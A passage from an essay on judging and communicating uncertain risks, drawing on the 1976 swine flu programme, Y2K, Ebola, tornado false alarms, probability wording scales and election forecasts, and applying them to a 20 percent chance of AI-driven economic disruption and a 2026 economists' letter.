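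By early March, investigators had found one death, 13 illnesses and perhaps 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. On 10 March, the CDC's outside advisers met to decide what to recommend. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They didn't tell one another these figures, which they regarded as personal judgement, not science. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered him.

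### "Unknown"

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole country. Manufacturers needed to order eggs within two weeks to make enough vaccine, so he presented the entire programme as a decision the government had to make immediately.

On 15 March, David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked how probable a pandemic was. A senior health official replied, "Unknown." Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that this had to mean more than zero, which was enough to act on. He said no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. Also on 15 March, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. In five days, private estimates of a 2 to 20 percent chance that the virus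 would spread had become a prediction that it would spread and be as deadly as in 1918. If each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500.

President Gerald Ford got no clearer answer. His top health official, Theodore Cooper, refused to give a probability, although he once offered "one to 99". On 24 March, Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Russell Alexander wasn't invited. Ford asked who favoured mass vaccination, and every hand went up. He offered to hear doubts in private and waited in the Oval Office. He then went to the press room and announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. One of the scientists later regretted not having told him to hold off until the threat was clearly real.

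### Forty million vaccinations

No further outbreak followed. In April and May, researchers asked 15 experts for anonymous estimates, and Dowdle reports that the experts put the chance of more swine flu outbreaks at 10 percent. But the programme had no procedure for slowing down. Manufacturers delayed it by refusing to release vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits. Congress agreed to do so in August, after an unidentified disease killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. Many people feared it was swine flu, but it turned out to be what is now called Legionnaires' disease.

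Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official explained that among 100,000 people aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve die on an ordinary day, so some were bound to die just after being vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told reporters this before the first injection.

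The next problem was real. In November, doctors in Minnesota reported several vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The CDC's figures soon suggested that vaccination had made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, while *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* gives a preliminary figure of about seven. Either way, the risk was small. At the CDC's estimates of one case in 105,000 people and one death in two million, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. But there was no swine flu outbreak for the vaccine to prevent. Investigators traced every new case to pigs except one in Missouri.

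In February 1977, the new administration replaced Sencer. Most reporters assumed he was paying for the failure of the programme.

### What Neustadt and Fineberg would have changed

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend putting numbers on judgements. If one adviser says 2 percent and another says 20, each has to explain why, and the explanations show what the decision depends on. In March 1976, everyone could agree on "a possibility" without discovering how much they differed. Neustadt and Fineberg expected doctors to resist this advice. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give odds, and many of their colleagues thought precise figures would mislead the public.

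They would also have separated making the vaccine from using it. The two-week deadline applied only to the eggs. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was like buying insurance, and that the government had failed to treat production as a separate decision.

Finally, they would have decided in advance what would change the plan. Russell Alexander asked this question, and Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should ask it even if they can't get experts to state odds. The government could, for example, have made the vaccine in the spring and started injections only after a second outbreak of a specified size. An automatic trigger like this would have had to leave enough time to act. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, and Sencer's staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country before then. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt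 and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months if the virus had reappeared.

### Wrong or only unlucky?

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions. If a $135 million programme prevented half of that loss, the cost-loss model would roughly justify it when the chance of an epidemic was above 135 ÷ 3,000, or 4.5 percent. The advisers' private estimates ranged from 2 to 20 percent, so the decision depended on which of them was right, and Ford had good reason to want a number. At the 10 percent that the 15 experts gave, the programme would have been worth funding.

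That calculation assumes most people would accept the vaccine. *From jurisdiction to veridiction* (Zhikharevich and Paul, 2025) describes the fuller analysis by Schoenbaum and colleagues. At a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, vaccinating everyone gave the largest net benefit only if each injection cost less than 50 cents to administer. The benefits of offering the vaccine only to people over 25 would exceed the costs if at least 59 percent accepted. Cooper was aiming for 95 percent. In August a Gallup poll found that 53 percent of Americans intended to get the injection, but only about one in five did.

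The paralysis is weaker evidence against the March decision than people tend to assume. The 1918 pandemic killed about one American in 250. If we count only deaths, a fully effective vaccine that kills one person in two million is worth giving when the chance of another such pandemic is above one in 8,000. Even the pessimistic estimate of one in 2,500 is above that threshold, though antibiotics would have made a repeat less deadly.

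The advisers' private odds are a little suspect because Neustadt and Fineberg collected them after it was clear that no pandemic had occurred, and people who know how something turned out tend to misremember how likely it seemed. But the anonymous estimate of 10 percent that researchers gathered in the spring of 1976, before the outcome was known, falls in the middle of the advisers' range.

On this evidence, buying the vaccine was reasonable even though it turned out not to be needed, but promising in March to vaccinate everyone was a mistake. The government gained nothing by promising so early, and it gave up the chance to learn from a summer in which the virus didn't spread. Waiting would have spared several hundred people a serious illness, though it wouldn't have saved much money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the $134 million in Sencer's original estimate.

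Sencer and the programme's manager, Millar, have since defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate", but still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. This is a good argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for using it, because mass vaccination also put lives at risk.

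The World Health Organization chose to wait and see, which turned out to be right. But Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, finds that it did so because its members had limited ability to produce vaccine. Crediting the organisation with better judgement simply because no pandemic came is also outcome bias.

### When preparation may have prevented the harm

Nobody can credit vaccination with stopping swine flu in 1976, because the virus never spread widely. The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

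The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was wasted, since countries and small businesses that did little to prepare had few serious problems. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs in Britain, replies that the danger was real and that engineers removed it in time. Some faults remained, including one in a Sheffield computer that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

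A quiet New Year's Day can't settle whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that the fault would cause a disaster if nobody prepared, and that preparation had a 90 percent chance of preventing it. If people prepare and nothing happens, she should lower her 20 percent estimate only to about 18 percent, because she expected a quiet day either way.

She can learn more from a country that did nothing. If such a country had only a 20 percent chance of escaping a real danger, its escape should lower her estimate that the danger was real to about 5 percent. But countries that started late could buy software that other people had already repaired. If that gave them a 70 percent chance of escaping, her estimate should fall only to 15 percent. Much of the dispute between Quiggin and Thomas is therefore about how much unprepared countries benefited from other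 people's work.

Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's 2014 essay on Ebola, *The Real Reason Everyone Should Panic*, raises the same difficulty. She argued that the outbreak in West Africa could be contained cheaply only if the world acted at once, and that its failure to do so was a bad sign for how it would handle harder problems. She didn't predict an epidemic in America, where she expected hospitals to cope with the few cases that arrived. Since Ebola never became a global pandemic, a reader who remembers only the title might mistake the essay for a false alarm.

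That September, the CDC had published a model in which Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by late January if nothing changed. In the same model, the epidemic could be nearly over by January if about 70 percent of patients received care that kept them from infecting others. The whole epidemic had about 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths. Foreign governments sent money, doctors and troops, and West Africans changed how they nursed the sick and buried the dead. Cases in Liberia were falling before many of the American treatment centres opened, so it is unclear how much the foreign response helped. Still, it would be unfair to judge a forecast of what would happen without action by what happened after people acted.

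### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, while allowing for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

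These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe how people responded to each warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that they had little idea how often warnings in their own county were false. The actual share of false warnings didn't predict whether respondents reported taking shelter, though people may not do what they report. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms may lead to more deaths, but that most people don't stop responding to warnings because of them.

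LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided over a series of simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. Participants made worse decisions both when false alarms were very common and when they were very rare. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

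These studies concern warnings that people hear many times. The effect of a single famous false alarm is less clear. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* mentions lasting damage to public confidence after the 1976 vaccination programme. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing soon after the programme ended, thought its effect on the general public had been small, but added that nobody had good information.

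The official can include lost trust in the cost of a warning. Suppose each false alarm would make her next programme 5 percent less effective, and that programme would otherwise save 10 on average. A false alarm then costs her an extra 0.5. For a programme that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 50, this raises the action threshold from 10 percent to about 11. Only a much larger loss of trust would justify ignoring a 20 percent chance.

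### Judging one warner

Suppose the official wonders whether to trust someone who has given five warnings, each at 20 percent. He may be well calibrated, or he may be an alarmist who says 20 percent when the real chance is 2 percent. At first she thinks the two are equally likely. The table shows how likely she should think each one is once she knows how many of the five disasters happened, assuming the disasters were independent.

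| Disasters that happened | Chance if he is well calibrated | Chance if he is an alarmist | Her belief that he is well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 90% | 27% |
| One | 41% | 9% | 82% |
| Two | 20% | 0.4% | 98% |

After five false alarms, a decision-maker should trust a forecaster less, but should still put the chance that the forecaster is well calibrated at about one in four. After ten in a row, that chance falls to about 12 percent. A single correct warning is strong evidence of good calibration, provided the decision-maker chose the forecaster before knowing their record. If 100 alarmists each give five such warnings, about ten of them will be right at least once, and television programs tend to invite those ten.

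She should judge people who dismiss warnings by the same standard. Suppose a sceptic gave each of the five disasters no chance, and one of them happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the warner gets 0.04 for each of the four false alarms and 0.64 for the disaster, a total of 0.8. The sceptic gets 1, although he was right four times out of five. If none of the disasters happens, the sceptic gets 0 and the warner gets 0.2.

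Few people give enough comparable warnings about rare disasters for a score to reveal much about their judgment, so anyone judging them also has to look at the reasons they gave at the time. Kilbourne expected a pandemic partly because he believed in an 11-year cycle, based on three dates. If swine flu had spread in the autumn of 1976, he would have looked prescient, but his theory would have been no better. Russell Alexander would have looked reckless for suggesting a pause, even though he had asked the most useful question at the meeting.

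Anyone who receives a warning should get the reasons in writing at the time, along with the odds, the deadline and the evidence that would change the warner's mind. If the warner explains the reasons only afterwards, knowing the outcome may influence the explanation.

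## How people understand stated odds

An official can misunderstand the odds even when a warning states them in writing. Many warnings use a verbal probability, which is a word or phrase such as "unlikely" or "a real chance", instead of a number. People who write these phrases tend to assume that everyone reads them the same way. In 1951, a group of American intelligence officials discovered that they had all approved a phrase without ever agreeing on its meaning.

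### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence officials published an estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

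A government should pay up to 10 to prevent a loss of 50 if the chance of that loss is 20 percent, and up to 40 if the chance is 80 percent. If the board's members had written down numbers, they would have noticed that gap at once. Sencer's "strong possibility" of a swine flu pandemic hid a similar disagreement in 1976.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched five phrases to ranges of odds. Kent particularly wanted readers to understand that "unlikely" left about a one-in-four chance, so that if an estimate called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane by November 1965, he still might. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted. One accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and Kent admitted that many readers would miss the distinctions anyway. He gave up on printing the chart in the back of every estimate. But Wark's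 *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that suggests Kent was right to worry about how readers understood these phrases. The survey found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Where 20 percent falls on official scales

Other official bodies have since adopted scales like Kent's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has one with seven phrases. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes the one British intelligence uses. A 20 percent chance has a different phrase on each scale.

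| Scale | Phrase for 20 percent | Range the phrase covers, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Probably not | 20 to 40 |
| IPCC | Unlikely | Below 33 |
| British intelligence | Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20 |

If the official's estimate rose from 20 to 25 percent, a British analyst would change "highly unlikely" to "unlikely", while a climate scientist would keep the same phrase. At 22 percent, the British analyst would have no obvious phrase, because the British scale leaves gaps between its ranges. Britain's public register of national risks uses a version without that gap, in which "highly unlikely" covers 5 to 25 percent, according to The Record. The IPCC's "very unlikely" means less than 10 percent, so it describes different odds from the British "highly unlikely".

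The UK government explains that analysts use words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a figure like 55 percent as more precise than it is. Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information and how quickly the situation is changing. This keeps the chance of an event separate from the strength of the evidence, much as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend. But readers who haven't seen the scale still have to guess what the words mean.

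### What readers hear in "unlikely"

Readers often misjudge the probability that a phrase such as "unlikely" is meant to convey. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that each sentence's authors had meant. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

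Letting some of these participants open a table of the official meanings at any time helped only a little. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase worked better. The median reading fell to 24 percent for "unlikely" and 17 percent for "very unlikely", and the share of readings outside the official ranges fell from 53 to 41 percent.

The experiment may exaggerate the confusion about "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues created all three of their "unlikely" sentences by rewriting ones that said "likely", and two became double negatives. One called it unlikely that there had not been significant man-made warming. Participants who lost track of the negatives could have given the probability of the wrong event.

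The general pattern has held up in a much larger study, though. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27 percent of interpretations matched the official meaning. Even with the numbers included, only 40 percent did.

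The reason isn't clear. One of the researchers suggested that people's opinions affect how they interpret what they read, but the Illinois experiment found no consistent link between participants' interpretations and their attitudes to the environment. Perhaps some readers understood the official range but didn't believe it.

Budescu would change the scale to match how people already use its phrases. He and his colleagues built a new scale from the meanings Americans gave to four of the phrases, then tested it on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40 percent of those answers matched the new scale, compared with 26 percent for the official one. But Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently.

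Someone told that disruption is "unlikely" may therefore overestimate a 20 percent chance. Suppose a minister is considering the earlier programme that costs 15 and is worth funding only if the chance of disruption is at least 30 percent. If he takes "unlikely" to mean 33 percent, he will approve it, although a 20 percent chance doesn't justify the cost.

### Phrases that point in opposite directions

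A reader may take "unlikely" as advice to do nothing. In 1999, the Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that phrases can suggest different decisions even when people think they mean the same odds. They asked participants whether an acquaintance with migraines should try an expensive new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People translate both phrases into a probability of roughly 30 percent. Yet about nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment, compared with about a third of those who read "quite uncertain". Among those given a probability of 30 to 35 percent, a little under 60 percent recommended it.

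"Some possibility" draws attention to reasons the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons it might not. "Unlikely" is also negative, so the minister could take it to mean 33 percent and still do less than he would after hearing "a 20 percent chance". The two errors have opposite effects on what he does, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Someone who wants to influence the minister can do it through wording, without stating a false probability. Given a 20 percent chance of disruption, an advocate of preparation can say there is "a real chance" of it, and an opponent can say it is "doubtful". The minister can protect herself by rephrasing the claim with the opposite emphasis. If she would be equally willing to say "there is some possibility of disruption" and "disruption is quite uncertain", neither phrase should affect her decision.

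### The 29 percent chance of a Trump victory

A number leaves less room for dispute about what the forecaster said, but people can still misunderstand it. The best-known example is the 29 percent chance Nate Silver gave Donald Trump of winning the 2016 election. Slate Star Codex points out that superforecasters had given Brexit a 23 percent chance shortly before British voters chose it that June. Anyone who treated both forecasts as a "no" was wrong twice in five months, though the forecasters may still have been well calibrated.

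Other forecasters gave Hillary Clinton as much as a 99 percent chance. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) blame the highest figures on forecasters failing to allow for all the errors in polls, including errors that many polls share. Someone who had trusted Silver and a forecaster who gave Trump 1 percent equally before the election should have favoured Silver by 29 to 1 after Trump won. Instead, many people criticised forecasters in general for getting it wrong.

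Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret election forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans polling results for an imaginary Senate race. Some participants saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. In a close race, these numbers look very different. The researchers calculated that a candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote had an 87 percent chance of winning.

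Participants who saw only the 87 percent chance of winning put the candidate's chance at 69.9 percent on average, which leaves about 30 percent for an opponent whose stated chance was 13 percent. But they also expected the candidate to get 64.6 percent of the vote, which would be a landslide. Those who saw only the 55 percent projected vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote and put the chance of winning at 59.6 percent.

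This is partly because some people confuse the chance of winning with the vote share. Among participants who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one percentage point of it. Someone told that AI has a 20 percent chance of upending the labour market could make the same mistake and conclude that AI will take 20 percent of jobs.

The average answer of 69.9 percent doesn't prove that people misread the 87 percent forecast. The researchers asked people how likely they thought the candidate was to win, so someone who remembered the 2016 election could have understood the forecast and still distrusted it. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge this and add that most forecasters do understate their uncertainty.

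### Whether high odds make people stop trying

A forecast can also change what people do. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each to play a voting game. Over five rounds, players saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, then decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Players voted less often as the odds moved away from even. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower at a 70 percent chance of winning than at 50 percent, and 6.9 points lower at 90 percent. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

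Players' skill with probabilities made no difference, and few misremembered the numbers. So people can understand the odds and still respond in ways forecasters may not want. If an 80 percent chance of no disruption has the same effect, people might be less willing to prepare.

I doubt the result carries over directly. A single vote matters less in a lopsided election, but a worker's savings help her if she loses her job, whatever other people have done. The stakes in the game were also tiny, and the evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite field experiments in which phone calls telling voters that a race was close raised turnout, but postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect. Researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had read the postcards. So it is uncertain whether forecasts kept many Clinton supporters at home in 2016.

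Some evidence suggests that stated odds also influence people with money at risk. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House because its model handled partial results badly. Their chances on a betting market soon rose above 50 percent too, and US government bond yields rose slightly. Traders may have copied the website, or they may have misread the same early results themselves.

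### "One in five" or "20 percent"

Some psychologists think people would make fewer mistakes if forecasters replaced percentages with counts, such as "three in ten days." Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought it would rain for 30 percent of the day, and others thought it would rain over 30 percent of the area. The forecast means that it rains on about three in ten days like tomorrow.

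A forecaster can't explain a 20 percent chance of disruption from AI by pointing to similar decades, because there are none. She can instead say, "Of the events I give a 20 percent chance, about one in five should happen." This makes clear that she is not predicting that a fifth of something will change.

The strongest evidence that counts help comes from problems that require people to combine several probabilities. Suppose the chance of disruption is 20 percent, and the official is watching for a sign that appears before 90 percent of disruptions but also in 30 percent of cases where no disruption follows. Few people can work out from those percentages how likely disruption is once the sign appears. The problem is easier if she imagines 100 possible futures. Disruption comes in 20 of them, and the sign appears in 18 of those. It also appears in 24 of the other 80. The sign therefore appears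 in 42 futures, and disruption follows in 18 of them, or 43 percent.

Counts like these, which include every case, are called natural frequencies. In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, using natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16 to 46 percent. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a smaller average improvement, from about 4 to 24 percent. The gain is still large, but most people answered incorrectly even with natural frequencies.

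"One in five" on its own doesn't have this advantage, because it gives people nothing to combine. It may also alarm people more than "20 percent" does. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, 21 percent refused to discharge him. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, 41 percent refused. The researchers suggest that more refused because a count leads people to picture actual violent patients.

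Stating odds as a count of people can also change the meaning of an economic forecast. "There is a 20 percent chance that AI will replace most workers" means that most workers will probably keep their jobs, with a substantial chance that they won't. Rewording it as "Twenty out of every 100 workers will lose their jobs" turns it into a prediction that a fifth of the workforce will definitely lose their jobs. A forecaster who uses "one in five" should make clear that she is counting possible futures, not people.

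### Overweighting and neglect

Even people who know exactly what a probability means may not give it the right weight. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They summarised the choices with a formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p. For losses, it is

w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1 ÷ 0.69).

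According to this formula, people treat a 1 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 4 percent, and a 90 percent chance as if it were about 77 percent. They treat a 20 percent chance as about 26 percent, a fairly small distortion compared with the fourfold exaggeration at 1 percent. If the official weighed probabilities this way, she would pay up to 13 for a programme worth 10.

People tend to give an unlikely outcome too little weight when they learn about a risk from experience rather than from stated odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered participants a choice between a certain gain of 3 and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 4 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. The gamble was chosen by 36 percent of participants who were told the odds and 88 percent of those who had to discover them by sampling outcomes on a computer. Many in the second group sampled only a few times.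 Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 21 percent chance of seeing it pay every time.

Most workers have lived through several new technologies, none of which upended the economy. If they rely on that experience, they may give a 20 percent chance too little weight, even though people who see the same odds stated in a gamble would give them slightly too much.

Strong feelings about an outcome can lead people to almost ignore its probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1 percent, and only $10 if it was 99 percent. For a possible loss of $20, the answers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical, but the results suggest that a vivid account of human extinction could lead people to ignore whether its probability is 1 percent or 20 percent.

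Whether a number sounds large also depends on what people compare it with. Lina Khan described herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom), the probability she gave to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was only 15 percent. The British scale labels that "highly unlikely", but few people would be optimistic about a flight with the same chance of crashing. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that her figure was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015 percent. They think experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

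This criticism is fair when someone uses a number only to express a mood, but it is weaker when the listener calculates with the number. If a loss of 100 has a 15 percent chance of happening, a measure certain to prevent it is worth 15, whether or not the person who gave the estimate felt hopeful. Khan also stated her estimate, which listeners would not have known if she had said only that she was an optimist.

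### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An expert may avoid saying "20 percent, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 40" because she expects people to stop trusting her. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it with a vague statement that it might be higher or lower.

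People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or a vague statement, but it reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement was vague. Kerr and colleagues (2023) found similar results in an international experiment with more than 10,000 people. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in Covid statistics but not in their source, while a vague statement lowered trust in both. The results for ranges were similar whether the figures described the present or predicted the future.

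These ranges were much narrower than 2 to 40 percent, and an expert who gives such a wide one may seem to know nothing. People also lose trust when they hear that the evidence is weak. In Schneider and colleagues (2021), participants who were told that the evidence for wearing eye protection against Covid was of low quality trusted the information less than those who were told it was of high quality. That is a reasonable response, and an expert who hid the weakness to keep people's trust would be misleading them.

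False confidence can also make people less willing to act later, when events fall short of what they were told. In an experiment on Covid vaccines by Batteux and colleagues (2022), some participants read a confident announcement that a vaccine would work, and others read that its effectiveness was uncertain. After both groups saw disappointing results, willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version. The official can expect something similar if she promises a disruption that never comes, in addition to the effect of repeated false alarms.

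### Wording a 20 percent chance

Suppose the official has to tell the public about her estimate. She could write:

"If governments do nothing new, there is about a 20 percent chance that AI will cause US unemployment to average more than 10 percent in some year before 2038. It probably won't happen, but it is slightly more likely than rolling a six with one die. Well-informed people's estimates range from 2 to 40 percent, mainly because they disagree about how quickly businesses will adopt AI."

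Stating the number prevents readers from taking "unlikely" to mean 33 percent, and naming the event should stop them from thinking that AI will take 20 percent of jobs. Saying "probably won't happen" makes them less likely to mistake the forecast for a prediction of disaster, and the comparison with a die makes them less likely to dismiss it. Of the ways to admit uncertainty, giving a range seems to reduce trust the least, and explaining the range helps readers know what evidence to look for. If an official scale requires her to write "unlikely" or "highly unlikely", she should print the number next to the term every time, because few readers will look up what the term means.

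Researchers have tested most of these elements separately, but they may work differently together. The studies also measure different things. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers reported the intended probability, while Teigen and Brun looked at what people recommended. A format can improve one without improving the other. For example, stating the odds as a number of patients made them more vivid but nearly doubled the share of clinicians who refused a discharge. More refusals would be an improvement only if clinicians had been too willing to discharge patients.

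Most participants also had little reason to think hard, because they earned a few dollars or judged imaginary patients and faced no lasting consequences. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, adding the probability of freezing improved decisions, but players made the same choice many times and quickly learned the cost of a wrong one. A worker who hears that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing transformative disruption gets no such practice. She may study the forecast more carefully because her career is at stake, or she may ignore it out of fear.

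The official can at least test her wording before publishing it. She could show it to a few dozen people and ask what odds they think she means, and then whether they would pay for a particular precaution. The first question would reveal misreadings, and the second would show whether people who understood the odds were still treating "probably not" as "no". Kent's office had been producing estimates for about five months before anyone asked what odds people took its wording to mean.

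## Warning the public about AI without overstating or dismissing

Most people will encounter the official's warning in a headline, column or post that someone else wrote, however carefully she words it. Two warnings about AI spread this way in 2026. In July, a group of economists warned of an economic transformation without giving a probability. In September, a researcher at Anthropic gave a probability of human extinction.

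### The economists' letter

On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and steer AI towards complementing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham.

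The letter's "may" and "could" fit a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, which probably made it easier to collect signatures. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has long doubted forecasts of large productivity gains from AI, signed. So did the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who thinks it "highly plausible" that AI will drastically transform economies, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). But an official who reads the letter can't tell how likely the signatories think the transformation is, and the signatories may not know how much they disagree. Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same problem with "a serious possibility". The organisers could have asked each signatory for a probability and added a fifth sentence with the median and the range.

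Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it was "too weak" because it gave governments no principle to follow. He wants companies to design AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Journalists summarised the four sentences in very different ways. The ABC News headline kept "we must act now" and the risk to jobs, but left out the possible gains and the word "may". SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) turned a request for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" into a call for regulation, a word the letter doesn't contain. According to the headline of Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026), hundreds of economists admitted that they were "flying blind".

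That last headline is fair to some of the organisers. Cunningham did compare the situation to driving in fog, although Lichtenberg credits the remark to Korinek. Korinek's actual comment was that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", but someone who read only the headline might conclude that economists know too little to recommend anything.

### "A job apocalypse is unlikely"

In August, Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and expected an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). The "now" in the headline suggests that he had changed his mind since July, but in the same interview he repeated the letter's main points, including the need to act now.

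The two positions need not conflict. An event with a 20 percent chance is unlikely but may still happen. The letter also covers a transformation of the economy over ten years, while Brynjolfsson's unemployment forecast in the interview was for 2030. Suppose, for example, that he sees a 3 percent chance that AI pushes unemployment above 10 percent by 2030, a 15 percent chance that it does so by 2036, and a 50 percent chance that it transforms the economy by 2036, mostly through faster growth. He could then consistently sign the letter, call a job apocalypse unlikely and support any programme with an action threshold below 15 percent.

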